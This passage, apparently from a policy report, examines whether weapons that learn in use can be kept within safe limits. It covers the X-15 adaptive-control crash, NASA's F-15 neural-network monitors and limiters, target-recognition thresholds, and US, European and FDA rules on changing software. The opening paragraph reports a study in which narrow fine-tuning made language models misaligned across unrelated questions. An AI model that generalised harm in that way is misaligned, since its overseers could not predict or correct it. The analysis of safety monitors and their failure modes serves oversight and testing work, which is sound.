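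Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the cause by comparing the network's internal activity before and after the narrow training. The activity had shifted in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated ones. This suggests that the network uses some of the same internal features for both, so training that adjusts them for one set of questions also adjusts them for the other. No training schedule they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less harm elsewhere. The harm was uneven, though, and they could use the network's activity before training to partly predict which questions it would affect. If that result holds up, engineers may one day be able to estimate an update's side effects in advance and use the estimate to choose their tests.

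Only part of this applies to target recognition. A recogniser that can output only "tank", "lorry" or "bus" cannot express opinions or lie, so the 40.7% does not measure how often it would misidentify a bus. The researchers also deliberately chose harmful training data, whereas most of what a munition's sensors would record is ordinary scenery. The result is more directly relevant to weapons that use a language model, or a model that combines images and language, to interpret orders or plan an attack.

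Experiments on recognisers themselves support the more general finding that limiting training to one subject does not limit its effects to that subject. Rabie and colleagues' radar classifier lost the ability to recognise old waveforms while learning only about new ones, and image classifiers taught new classes begin to misidentify old ones. An engineer who let a munition learn only from pictures of troop carriers would still have to test it on buses, lorries and ambulances afterwards.

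## Adaptive flight control: the X-15 crash and NASA's F-15 tests

The best public evidence on whether engineers can keep a system's learning within safe limits in a fast-moving machine comes from aircraft that adjust their own controls in flight. Laboratory experiments show how an update can go wrong, but they don't show whether such limits work in a machine like this. NASA has published detailed results from two such aircraft programmes. One was the X-15, a rocket plane of the 1960s, which had a fatal crash in 1967. The other was a modified F-15 fighter on which a small neural network, constrained by several layers of limits, learned in flight during the 2000s. Both systems changed their own parameters using data from the flight, which makes them examples of learning in use, although neither chose targets.

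### How the X-15 adjusted its controls

An aircraft steers by tilting panels called control surfaces against the air. In thick air a small tilt turns the aircraft sharply, while near the edge of space the same tilt does almost nothing. The X-15 flew through both conditions in a flight of about 12 minutes. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket could take it above 350,000 feet, and it then glided back to land.

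The X-15's controller compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast the pilot wanted it to rotate, and tilted the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. In simplified form, tilt = k × (desired rate − actual rate), where k is called the gain. If k is too low, the aircraft responds slowly and wobbles. If k is too high, the controller repeatedly overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. The right value depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air.

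The pilot selected the gain on two of the three X-15s, while the third carried Honeywell's MH-96, which set its own gain. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, a sign that instability was near, and lowered it whenever the tremble exceeded a set size. Its designers therefore did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance. The gain could move only between a fixed minimum and maximum, so this was bounded learning in about its simplest form, with one adjustable number each for pitch (nose up and down), roll, and yaw (nose left and right).

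The system flew 65 times and worked well for most of that period. During re-entry it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controls did, which pilots appreciated. In denser air they rated the two systems about the same. But NASA also records serious faults. Sharp stick movements and electrical noise could lower the gain when the aircraft needed it to be high. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the tremble, and the MH-96 would then keep raising the gain past the point of instability. This happened on two flights. Each time, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch commands had used up all their movement.

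The MH-96 also made the aircraft harder to understand. It compensated for changes in speed or landing gear so smoothly that pilots lost cues they were used to, and they generally did not notice when an electronic component failed.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight second by second. The pilot was Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, the automatic controls that suppress oscillation. The nose drifted slowly to the right, and ground controllers told him he was "looking real good".

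Near the top of the climb, Adams took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he did this, but the evidence suggests he forgot. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. It spun three times and came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth between the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

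Barshi and colleagues trace the start of this accident to experimental equipment that nobody had required to pass environmental tests, not to the adaptive system. They think the aircraft would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. But they conclude that the adaptive system, the MH-96, produced the oscillations that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching it off would probably have prevented them.

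Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. That maximum was useful at the edge of space, where the control surfaces had almost no air to push against. In denser air it was far above the level at which the aircraft became unstable, and the gain did not always fall fast enough during descent. The gain stayed within its limit throughout, but the same limit applied at every altitude, when denser air needed a lower one. The fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to use it.

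Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the crash as the only one to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight controls. That is encouraging, though few crewed vehicles have had such controls. NASA later chose adaptive controls for its Space Launch System rocket that borrow concepts from the X-15, according to its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

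### What a proof of stability covers

After the early programmes, researchers moved from tuning adaptive controllers for performance to designing them so that they could prove stability, as *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* recounts. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the 1967 flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and with a modern adaptive controller of this newer kind. In both cases they assumed that the electrical fault had removed 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface. With the reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had. With the modern controller, it completed the flight.

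One important difference is that the modern controller can allow for a control surface reaching the end of its travel, which the MH-96 could not. When a surface can move no further, the aircraft cannot do what the controller commands, and no adjustment will remove the resulting error. The modern design calculates how much of the error comes from this limit, subtracts that part and learns only from the rest.

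Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". Their simulation cannot support so strong a claim. They modelled the fault as a control surface losing effectiveness, which is the kind of fault that the modern controller's mathematics allows for. A proof of stability is valuable, but it holds only for the faults that its equations describe. The real disturbance also corrupted data and confused the pilot, and the simulation reproduced neither his large wing-rocking manoeuvre nor his recovery from the spin.

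### The neural network on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help pilots land damaged aircraft. Engineers fitted a heavily modified F-15 with three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A conventional controller calculated a command, and the network added a correction. The correction was a weighted sum, w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …, where the b's were inputs such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's measured motion, and the w's were weights the network learned.

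The weights changed up to 80 times a second. If e is the error in the aircraft's response, the change in a weight w at each step was roughly −G(eb + λ|e|w)Δt. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with λ pulls the weight towards zero so that it does not grow indefinitely. The aircraft's sensors showed almost at once whether it was rotating as intended, so nobody had to label its data, as they would for a munition identifying vehicles.

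The tests used software to simulate damage to the aircraft. In one set, the software held the left tail surface still, so a command to raise the nose had only half the usual effect and also rolled the aircraft. In another, it changed how the canards, small extra wings near the nose, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable.

The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers worried most about a runaway command that would slam a control surface to one side. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the protection they built. Their first monitor switched the network off and returned to the conventional controls when a measurement such as acceleration passed a limit. In a test of a runaway pitch command, the monitor triggered at 6 g, as designed, but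 the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never triggered because the quantity it measured did not reach its limit.

They kept this monitor and added a "floating limiter", which checked the network's commands directly instead of waiting for the aircraft to react. The limiter kept a moving window around the current command. Within the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. The window could drift only slowly, so the network could build up a large correction over several seconds but not suddenly. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it there and stopped the learning. If this lasted for a tenth to a quarter of a second, the limiter switched the network off. The same runaway pitch command now produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

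Before relying on this limit, the team tested it by simulating a runaway command at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. They did not fly any condition in which the simulated load exceeded 80% of what the structure was designed to bear, unless further analysis cleared it. With the most severe simulated failures, however, the limiter sometimes switched the network off moments after it was engaged, when it was most needed. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reported that the only safety disengagements in flight came from very aggressive inputs by the pilots.

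### Where learning helped and where it hurt

The network did best when the aircraft became unstable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the measured phase margin, which is how far the controller's corrections can lag behind the aircraft's motion before oscillations start to grow. The lag is given in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full oscillation. A more negative canard setting means a more severe simulated failure.

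| Canard setting | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

Learning made no difference with the mildest failure, but with the most severe one in the table it restored almost all the margin that the aircraft had lost. A fixed controller would have stayed as tested while the aircraft became harder to fly. These results are good evidence that learning in use can make a machine's behaviour more consistent, at least when the machine has changed.

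However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated one of the test manoeuvres at the −1.50 setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed commands more closely than before, but its margin against fast oscillations shrank. Bosworth explains that the network worked to reduce the error in the response and had no measurement of stability, so beyond a certain point it reduced the error by using up the safety margin. The figures in the table therefore describe the aircraft after a particular sequence of manoeuvres, and a longer flight could have given different figures.

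Results with the frozen tail surface were worse. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With the surface frozen two degrees from its normal position, one pilot's rating for precise flying improved from 3 to 2 with the network on, while the other's worsened from 3 to 4 in pitch and to 7 in roll. The second pilot had experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of sync and amplify each other.

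Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced this oscillation to two weights. One had grown, which reduced the unwanted pitching caused by roll commands but distorted the response in roll. A larger value of the second weight would have cancelled the distortion, but that weight hardly changed. As a safeguard, the engineers had set the network to ignore errors below a cut-off, so that it would not keep adjusting to trivial ones. They set the cut-off at 120% of the errors they saw on a healthy aircraft in simulation. Every roll error during the formation task fell below it, even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the safeguard blocked the correction.

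The pilots were also learning. One pilot's rating for precise flying improved from 5 to 3 the second time he met a particular failure, because he had got used to it; the network was off both times. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report that with the network on, he noticed the handling improve markedly after about 30 seconds, when the recorded weights had also changed. They also tried giving the network a short practice manoeuvre before a different task, following another aircraft through a turn. His rating for getting onto the target improved from 4 to 3 with one failure and worsened from 3 to 5 with another. With only two pilots and a few flights, some of this is probably noise. But when a pilot and an aircraft are adapting to each other, the pilot faces, many times a minute, the same problem as the people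 in the laboratory studies whose AI partner changed.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a deeper fault in the design. One of the network's inputs was calculated from the same error that drove its learning. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computer created further errors, which made the weight grow even faster. A mathematical proof had shown that the original design's errors and weights would remain bounded, but a bounded error can still be an oscillation that a pilot rates 7. The team removed the input, simplified the cut-offs and slowed the learning. In later flights with frozen surfaces, the new version performed significantly better than both the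 old network and no network at all.

### Clipped corrections and run-time monitors

The F-15 suggests a general way to confine learning. Let u₀ be the command from a controller that engineers have fully tested, and let c be the correction that the learning part proposes. The machine then uses

u = u₀ + clip(c, −L, +L),

where "clip" means that any correction larger than L becomes L, and any below −L becomes −L. Whatever the learning part has learned, the command at any moment differs from the tested one by at most L. Forgetting, decoys or a plain programming error in the learning part cannot change that. Engineers can therefore treat the learning as a disturbance of known maximum size, much like a gust of wind, and check whether the tested controller can cope with it. They do not need to predict what the machine will learn.

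The guarantee assumes that the clipping component works, that the learning part cannot alter it, and that the tested controller is safe in the conditions the machine meets. Engineers also have to show that the machine can withstand every sequence of corrections up to L, which is harder than showing that it can withstand each one briefly. The X-15's control surfaces stayed within their mechanical limits on range and speed, but their back-and-forth movement within those limits broke the aircraft up.

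The effect of a correction can also accumulate. Suppose a munition's steering is allowed to learn to shift its heading by at most two degrees. If nothing corrects a two-degree shift over the last kilometre, the munition lands about 35 metres to one side (1,000 × tan 2°). An officer who wants to know whether a house beside the road is safe needs that distance, so somebody has to calculate it from the heading limit.

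As a second layer, a run-time monitor checks a quantity such as speed, position or command size, and returns control to the tested controller when that quantity passes a limit. The F-15's first monitor shows that even a simple, well-tested monitor must also measure something that reliably changes before the danger arrives, and must act while the tested controller can still recover. If the load on an aircraft can rise another 4.5 g after the switch, a monitor set at 6 g protects it only against loads above 10.5 g.

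Engineers can limit other things besides the final command, and the F-15 project combined several kinds of limit.

| What is limited | Example from the F-15 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No learning from small errors; network off outside set speeds and altitudes | The excluded data may be what the system needs to correct a fault |
| Parameters | A maximum and minimum for each weight | A value that is safe in one condition, or alongside certain other values, may be unsafe in another |
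| Outputs | The floating limiter on commands | Permitted commands can accumulate or alternate harmfully |
| Learning time | Learning stops when a command presses against the limiter | A system can learn something harmful before time runs out |

Limits on outputs give the firmest guarantee because they directly constrain what the machine does, whatever happens inside the network. Limits on parameters are weaker because engineers must still work out what behaviour each permitted set of values produces. This is manageable for one gain per axis, although it went wrong on the X-15. Nobody can do it exhaustively for millions of weights. Limits on inputs and learning time make harmful learning less likely but do not rule it out.

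Engineers can avoid much of this by changing the software only on the ground. In 2022 and 2023, the US military research agency DARPA used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test machine-learning software in air combat manoeuvres, with safety pilots aboard to take over if necessary. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They retrained the software between flights, and people could examine each version in simulation before it flew. The project is evidence that a fighter's software can adapt quickly without learning in the air, although a front-line unit would have fewer engineers and less time to check each version.

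### Does this work for choosing targets?

The aircraft results apply fairly directly to a munition that learns only how to steer. Its error can be measured, it can switch back to a tested controller, and it has no pilot whose corrections could conflict with its own, though delays could still make it oscillate.

Target recognition differs from flight control because a munition gets no prompt check on its answers like the one the F-15's sensors provided. Clipping is also much less useful. A slightly wrong steering command usually moves an aircraft slightly off course, but an attack either happens or does not, and a tiny change in a recogniser's score can change the decision. However, a loitering munition can usually hold its fire, though it then misses the target, whereas something must always be controlling an aircraft in flight. Holding fire is much more dangerous for a warship's gun facing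 an incoming missile.

Designers can set useful limits on learning in one part of target recognition, the threshold for attack. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a frozen recogniser gives every vehicle a score between 0 and 1, and the munition attacks only vehicles that score above a threshold. The munition may learn where to set the threshold, but only between 0.80 and 0.90. It might lower the threshold in mist, for instance, when real targets score lower. In tests with civilian vehicles, 0.5% scored above 0.90 and 2% scored above 0.80. If the munition examines 200 civilian vehicles, the expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.005 = 1 at the stricter threshold and 200 × 0.02 = 4 at the looser one.

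Whatever the munition learns, the expected number stays between 1 and 4. Testers don't need to try every threshold in between, because lowering the threshold can only add vehicles to those that qualify, so 0.80 must be the worst case. An enemy using decoys could lower the threshold to 0.80 but no further. An officer can therefore plan for the worst case without knowing the current setting, which gives the weapon some operational predictability even though it learns in use.

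A bounded risk can still be unacceptable. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 200 vehicles is about 63% at the stricter threshold and 98% at the looser one. Most commanders would have to refuse to use this munition on a road with civilian traffic at either setting. The 2% false-alarm rate is also an estimate. If it came from 20 false alarms among 1,000 test vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about six false alarms instead of four.

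The bound also fails if the recogniser changes, because the threshold does not control what score each vehicle gets. If an update raised the typical score of a bus from 0.30 to 0.85, the munition could begin attacking buses with its threshold still inside the permitted range. Letting the recogniser learn even a little would therefore remove the guarantee, unless engineers could separately limit how far any vehicle's score can move.

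It can fail even when nothing inside the munition has changed, because the mix of vehicles may differ from the test. Suppose 90% of the civilian vehicles in the test were cars, of which 1% scored above 0.80, and 10% were lorries, of which 11% did. The combined rate is the 2% in the example. On a road where half the civilian traffic is lorries, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%, so the expected number of false alarms among 200 civilian vehicles rises from 4 to 12. The maximum gain on the X-15 had the same weakness, since the gain stayed within its range while the surroundings changed what it meant.

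A run-time monitor could catch some of these failures. It could confirm that the threshold was in range, count the strikes, and check the munition's position and the time. It could also compare the share of vehicles scoring above 0.80 with the share in the tests, and make the munition hold its fire if the share was unusually high. That would be a reasonable warning sign, but it could also be triggered by a column of real troop carriers, and it would miss a single misclassified ambulance on a quiet road. The F-15's limiter could detect a runaway command because sensors and software can measure how fast a command changes. No comparable instrument on a munition measures whether the vehicle below is civilian, so the monitor would have to detect that error using the same kind of recognition it was supposed to check.

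## Regulators that demand retesting, require a fixed model or approve changes in advance

A monitor on board a munition can't reliably detect whether a changed recogniser still works, so people need another way to decide whether the changed weapon is acceptable. Regulators already make similar decisions about software. The US Department of Defense requires its developers to retest a weapon after it changes. European aviation guidance covers only models that stay fixed in service, and American aviation officials are also starting with fixed models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a set of future changes before the manufacturer makes them.

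### The Pentagon's retesting rule

American policy on autonomous weapons dates from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The current public version, the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a revision but not a radical change, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). One addition requires that the relevant staff be able to inspect, audit and explain the technologies and data sources used. Scharre (2023) connects this addition with the rise of deep learning since 2012. A weapon that kept changing its own parameters could hardly meet the requirement unless it saved each version.

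The directive does not forbid learning in use and never mentions machine learning. But after a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, can then order further tests of each new or revised state.

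According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon would have to be tested again if its operating state changed, "for example, due to machine learning". This is a sensible reading of the directive, but the directive's definitions leave some doubt about what counts as such a change. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A "state transition matrix" describes the system's ability to move from one state to another, and changes to this matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

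Suppose a loitering munition has three states: searching, attacking and returning home. Before learning, it switches from searching to attacking for one in every thousand buses it sees. After learning, it does so for one in twenty. The states and the possible moves between them stay the same, so the matrix shows this fiftyfold increase only if it includes how likely each move is.

A much broader reading would count the model's parameters as part of the operating state, so that every learning step created a revised state. The neural network on NASA's F-15 changed its weights up to 80 times a second, which would create up to 4,800 revised states a minute. Testers could not test each one and would have to examine the range of states instead. The general words "any further changes" probably cover learning whichever reading is used. It is unclear how much testing each change needs, and whether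 the weapon may stay in use in the meantime.

The department separately requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ so substantially that it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved". This rule suits planned upgrades better than gradual learning, because many small changes could add up to a substantial one without any of them seeming to need a review. But the wording also appears to let officials approve a tested range of behaviour at the outset, so a weapon that stayed within that range would keep its approval.

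The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the retesting rules. Legislation summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration.

The department also requires its testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements favour retraining by engineers over learning in use.

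### Retesting during a mission

A munition that learns in flight cannot return to a test range between changes, but it could run a limited test on board. Stored examples take up little memory, as in Rabie and colleagues' experiment, so the munition could carry a set of labelled images and try each proposed version on them before adopting it. If the new version failed, the munition would keep the old one. This check would be an automated testing tool, which the directive encourages "whenever feasible".

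Suppose the munition carries 300 pictures of buses and adopts a new version only if that version mistakes none of them for a troop carrier. A version that mistakes 1% of buses would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). If the munition proposed twenty such versions during a flight, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. The real figure would probably be lower because successive versions would share many mistakes, but a test strict enough for one update may still be too lenient for a long series.

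Retesting during a mission is feasible for old skills but mostly not for new ones. Tests on the stored images can show whether the munition has lost an old skill, but not whether it has learned correctly from a new scene, because nobody has labelled that scene. These tests also do not replace the directive's tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and they do not retrain the crew.

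*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in its performance. Testing is the main basis for indirect control. The directive adds some direct control by requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to stop or ask an operator before continuing. A munition out of radio contact can only stop, so its users depend almost wholly on indirect control, which untested learning weakens.

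### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, no revised directive appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Yearly review will help the policy keep up with technology in general, but a weapon that learned after every flight could change hundreds of times between reviews.

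The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, though it also calls for rigorous testing. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision brought weapons into service faster or compressed their testing. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel's proposal would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing.

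The memorandum requires security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is probably aimed at suppliers and hackers, but it is awkward for weapons that learn in use. An enemy who could influence a weapon's learning by putting out decoys would have some of the same power to modify it, without breaking into the system.

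Britain's equivalent policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, November 2024), is broader, covering military AI in general as well as weapons. It treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life, so passing a test before fielding is not enough. Like the American directive, it relies on people finding out about changes to a system in time to respond.

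### Aviation's preference for fixed models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its concept papers on machine learning, published in 2021 and 2024, cover models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance towards regulation by opening a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

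The way EASA wants developers to demonstrate safety explains the restriction. Developers first define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as altitude, weather and lighting. They then show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. Finally, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves like the one they tested. Each step depends on the one before. If the parameters changed in flight, the last check would be out of date after the first update.

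The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a learned model before it enters service, give it a version number and treat the next version as a design change. They would have to keep showing that a learning model is safe while it is in operation. The FAA favours gaining experience with learned AI, the easier kind, first, but it has not said that learning systems can never be safe.

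A fixed model suits civil aviation partly because runway markings rarely change, other pilots want to avoid a collision, and an airliner can usually divert if a system fails. If an army froze its recognition models for years, the enemy would repaint its vehicles and the models might no longer recognise them. The army could retrain and reissue the models, as the FAA's treatment of versions allows, but that would take time.

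A requirement for a fixed model would spare the regulator from having to judge the limits on learning, but it would also rule out some learning that seems fairly safe and useful within tested limits, such as the F-15 network's recovery of lost stability. Much less would be lost in target recognition, where nobody has comparable limits to offer.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that developers could improve every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices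 in December 2024.

A plan has three parts, and a plan for a munition could in principle have the same three. The last column of the table applies them to the hypothetical munition that learned where to set its threshold for attack while its recogniser stayed frozen.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | What a munition's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and whether they will be the same on every device | The threshold may move between 0.80 and 0.90, and nothing else may change |
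| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against set criteria and install the update | Changes only between flights, after a test on recorded civilian vehicles |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the tests control the risks | Up to four false alarms per 200 civilian vehicles instead of one, and up to twelve where half of them are lorries |

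The protocol matters most, because in it the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before knowing how the new version will perform. A careful plan needs separate pass marks for different groups of patients, since an update can raise overall accuracy while adding errors that fall mostly on one group. A munition's plan would likewise need separate pass marks for buses and ambulances.

Under FDA guidance, a plan can include changes that software makes automatically, as long as the plan says so, and it can let devices in different hospitals adapt differently. By approving such a plan, the agency would be allowing a device to learn within set limits. It wants those limits to be narrow. The first of the guiding principles it issued with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2023 is that a plan should be "focused and bounded". A manufacturer could not use a plan to give a device a new medical purpose.

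An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse or doctor position an ultrasound probe to capture usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In one supporting study, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used the software to scan patients, and cardiologists judged that the nurses could obtain pictures good enough for diagnosis. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. The agency's rule for this class of device requires a protocol that sets out how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the measures, pass marks and methods for testing changes.

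Mistakes by Caption Guidance are also fairly easy to correct. If an update made its advice worse, the nurse would probably see a poor picture and try again, and a doctor would still interpret the result. The FDA's approval of the plan is good evidence that regulators can define acceptable changes in advance, but only weak evidence that they could do so for a machine that makes an irreversible decision by itself.

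### What medicine has and a battlefield lacks

Medical devices receive steadier data than autonomous weapons do. Models drift in medicine too, as hospitals buy new scanners and treat new groups of patients, but patients don't try to fool the software. A test on last year's scans is usually a reasonable guide to performance on next month's, while a test on last year's vehicles may be a poor guide if the enemy has changed its camouflage in response to the weapon's performance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from constrained air defence to ground operations and cities. Learning in use is attractive in those settings, but they are also where a plan written in advance is most likely to omit something important.

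Medical software is also easier to check than a weapon, because a biopsy, a panel of specialists or the patient's later health can show whether it was correct. After an attack, soldiers may be able to inspect the wrecks, but those tell them only about the vehicles the weapon attacked. If a group of munitions scans 100 vehicles, including 20 troop carriers that are the intended targets, it might attack 16 of the carriers and two lorries. Inspectors who reached all 18 wrecks would find that 89% of the vehicles attacked were troop carriers, but they could not calculate the share of carriers missed because they would not know about the other four. Patients with a clear scan rarely have a biopsy either, but missed disease often shows up later, whereas a missed troop carrier drives away and leaves no wreck to inspect.

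Reports of harm are also harder to obtain for weapons than for medical devices. American manufacturers must notify the FDA of deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The system misses many incidents, but hospital staff are usually present when something goes wrong and can say which device they were using. A munition may strike behind enemy lines, destroy its own records and leave only witnesses who cannot contact its maker. Armed forces also have reason to hide failures that an enemy could exploit. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through review.

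The remaining difference is how much time there is to withdraw a bad version. A hospital that notices something odd can stop using the software, go back to the previous version and repeat the scan. With a munition, the first sign of a bad update may be a strike on a civilian bus. Commanders may also be unable to ground a fleet in the middle of a battle, when stopping could get their own soldiers killed. They will be under pressure to keep flying and hope that the strike was a fluke.

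### What defence programmes could build

Supporters of adaptive weapons can reply that most of medicine's advantages come from effort and regulation, and that armed forces could copy some of them. The clearest example is having correct answers to check a system against. On a test range, the testers know what every vehicle is, including the ones the munition ignores. NSPM-11 calls for a national security computing plan that should include an AI test range. It also orders agencies to start exchanging data and models and to submit standardised testing methods. Ukraine's collection of annotated battlefield frames shows that an army at war can label data on a large scale, although human labels on blurred images are less certain than testers' knowledge of which vehicles are on a range.

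Engineers could also test a new version without letting it control anything. A reusable drone could carry both its approved recogniser and a new one. Only the approved version would decide on attacks, while the new one recorded what it would have done. After fifty flights, analysts could examine every case in which the two disagreed. Checking only the disagreements would save a lot of work but would miss mistakes that both versions made. The approach suits reusable drones much better than munitions that explode, and it rules out learning during the mission.

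A drone with a radio link could transmit the image each attack is based on before the weapon strikes, for use in incident reports. The Senate panel's proposal would require systems to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, according to Arms Control Today. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require the Pentagon's test director to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons. The standards would include benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and the joint performance of people and machines. These benchmarks would serve as the pass marks for a change plan. Benchmarks for joint performance would matter especially for a weapon that keeps learning, because an update can improve the machine and still worsen the team's performance, as Bansal and colleagues found.

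Withdrawing an update would be fairly simple for a fleet that returned to base. Each drone could keep its last approved version, and a crew could restore it before the next flight. Commanders could also release an update to five drones before giving it to five hundred. This would be a valuable precaution in a fleet that shares updates, where one bad update could otherwise reach every drone on the same day.

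No defence programme can control how the enemy adapts. Testers can play the adversary and invent new decoys, which would make a plan's tests more demanding, but the real enemy can wait to see which tricks work. A plan could include an expiry date, so that permission to learn lapsed after a set number of flights or whenever the enemy fielded a new vehicle, but each renewal would bring back some of the delay that the plan was meant to avoid.

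All of this takes staff as well as technology, and the Pentagon has been short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. In February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions for this work. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

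These figures cover AI across the department, so they do not show that any particular weapon was poorly tested. But the overseeing office is part of the organisation that Directive 3000.09 makes responsible for guidance on testing AI in autonomous weapons. A medical manufacturer that wants a change plan has to pay for the data, tests and staff itself, and the FDA can reject the plan if these are inadequate. The Pentagon would write the plan, approve it and use the weapon, often under pressure to field it soon.

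## The ICRC's legal case against weapons whose functioning changes in use

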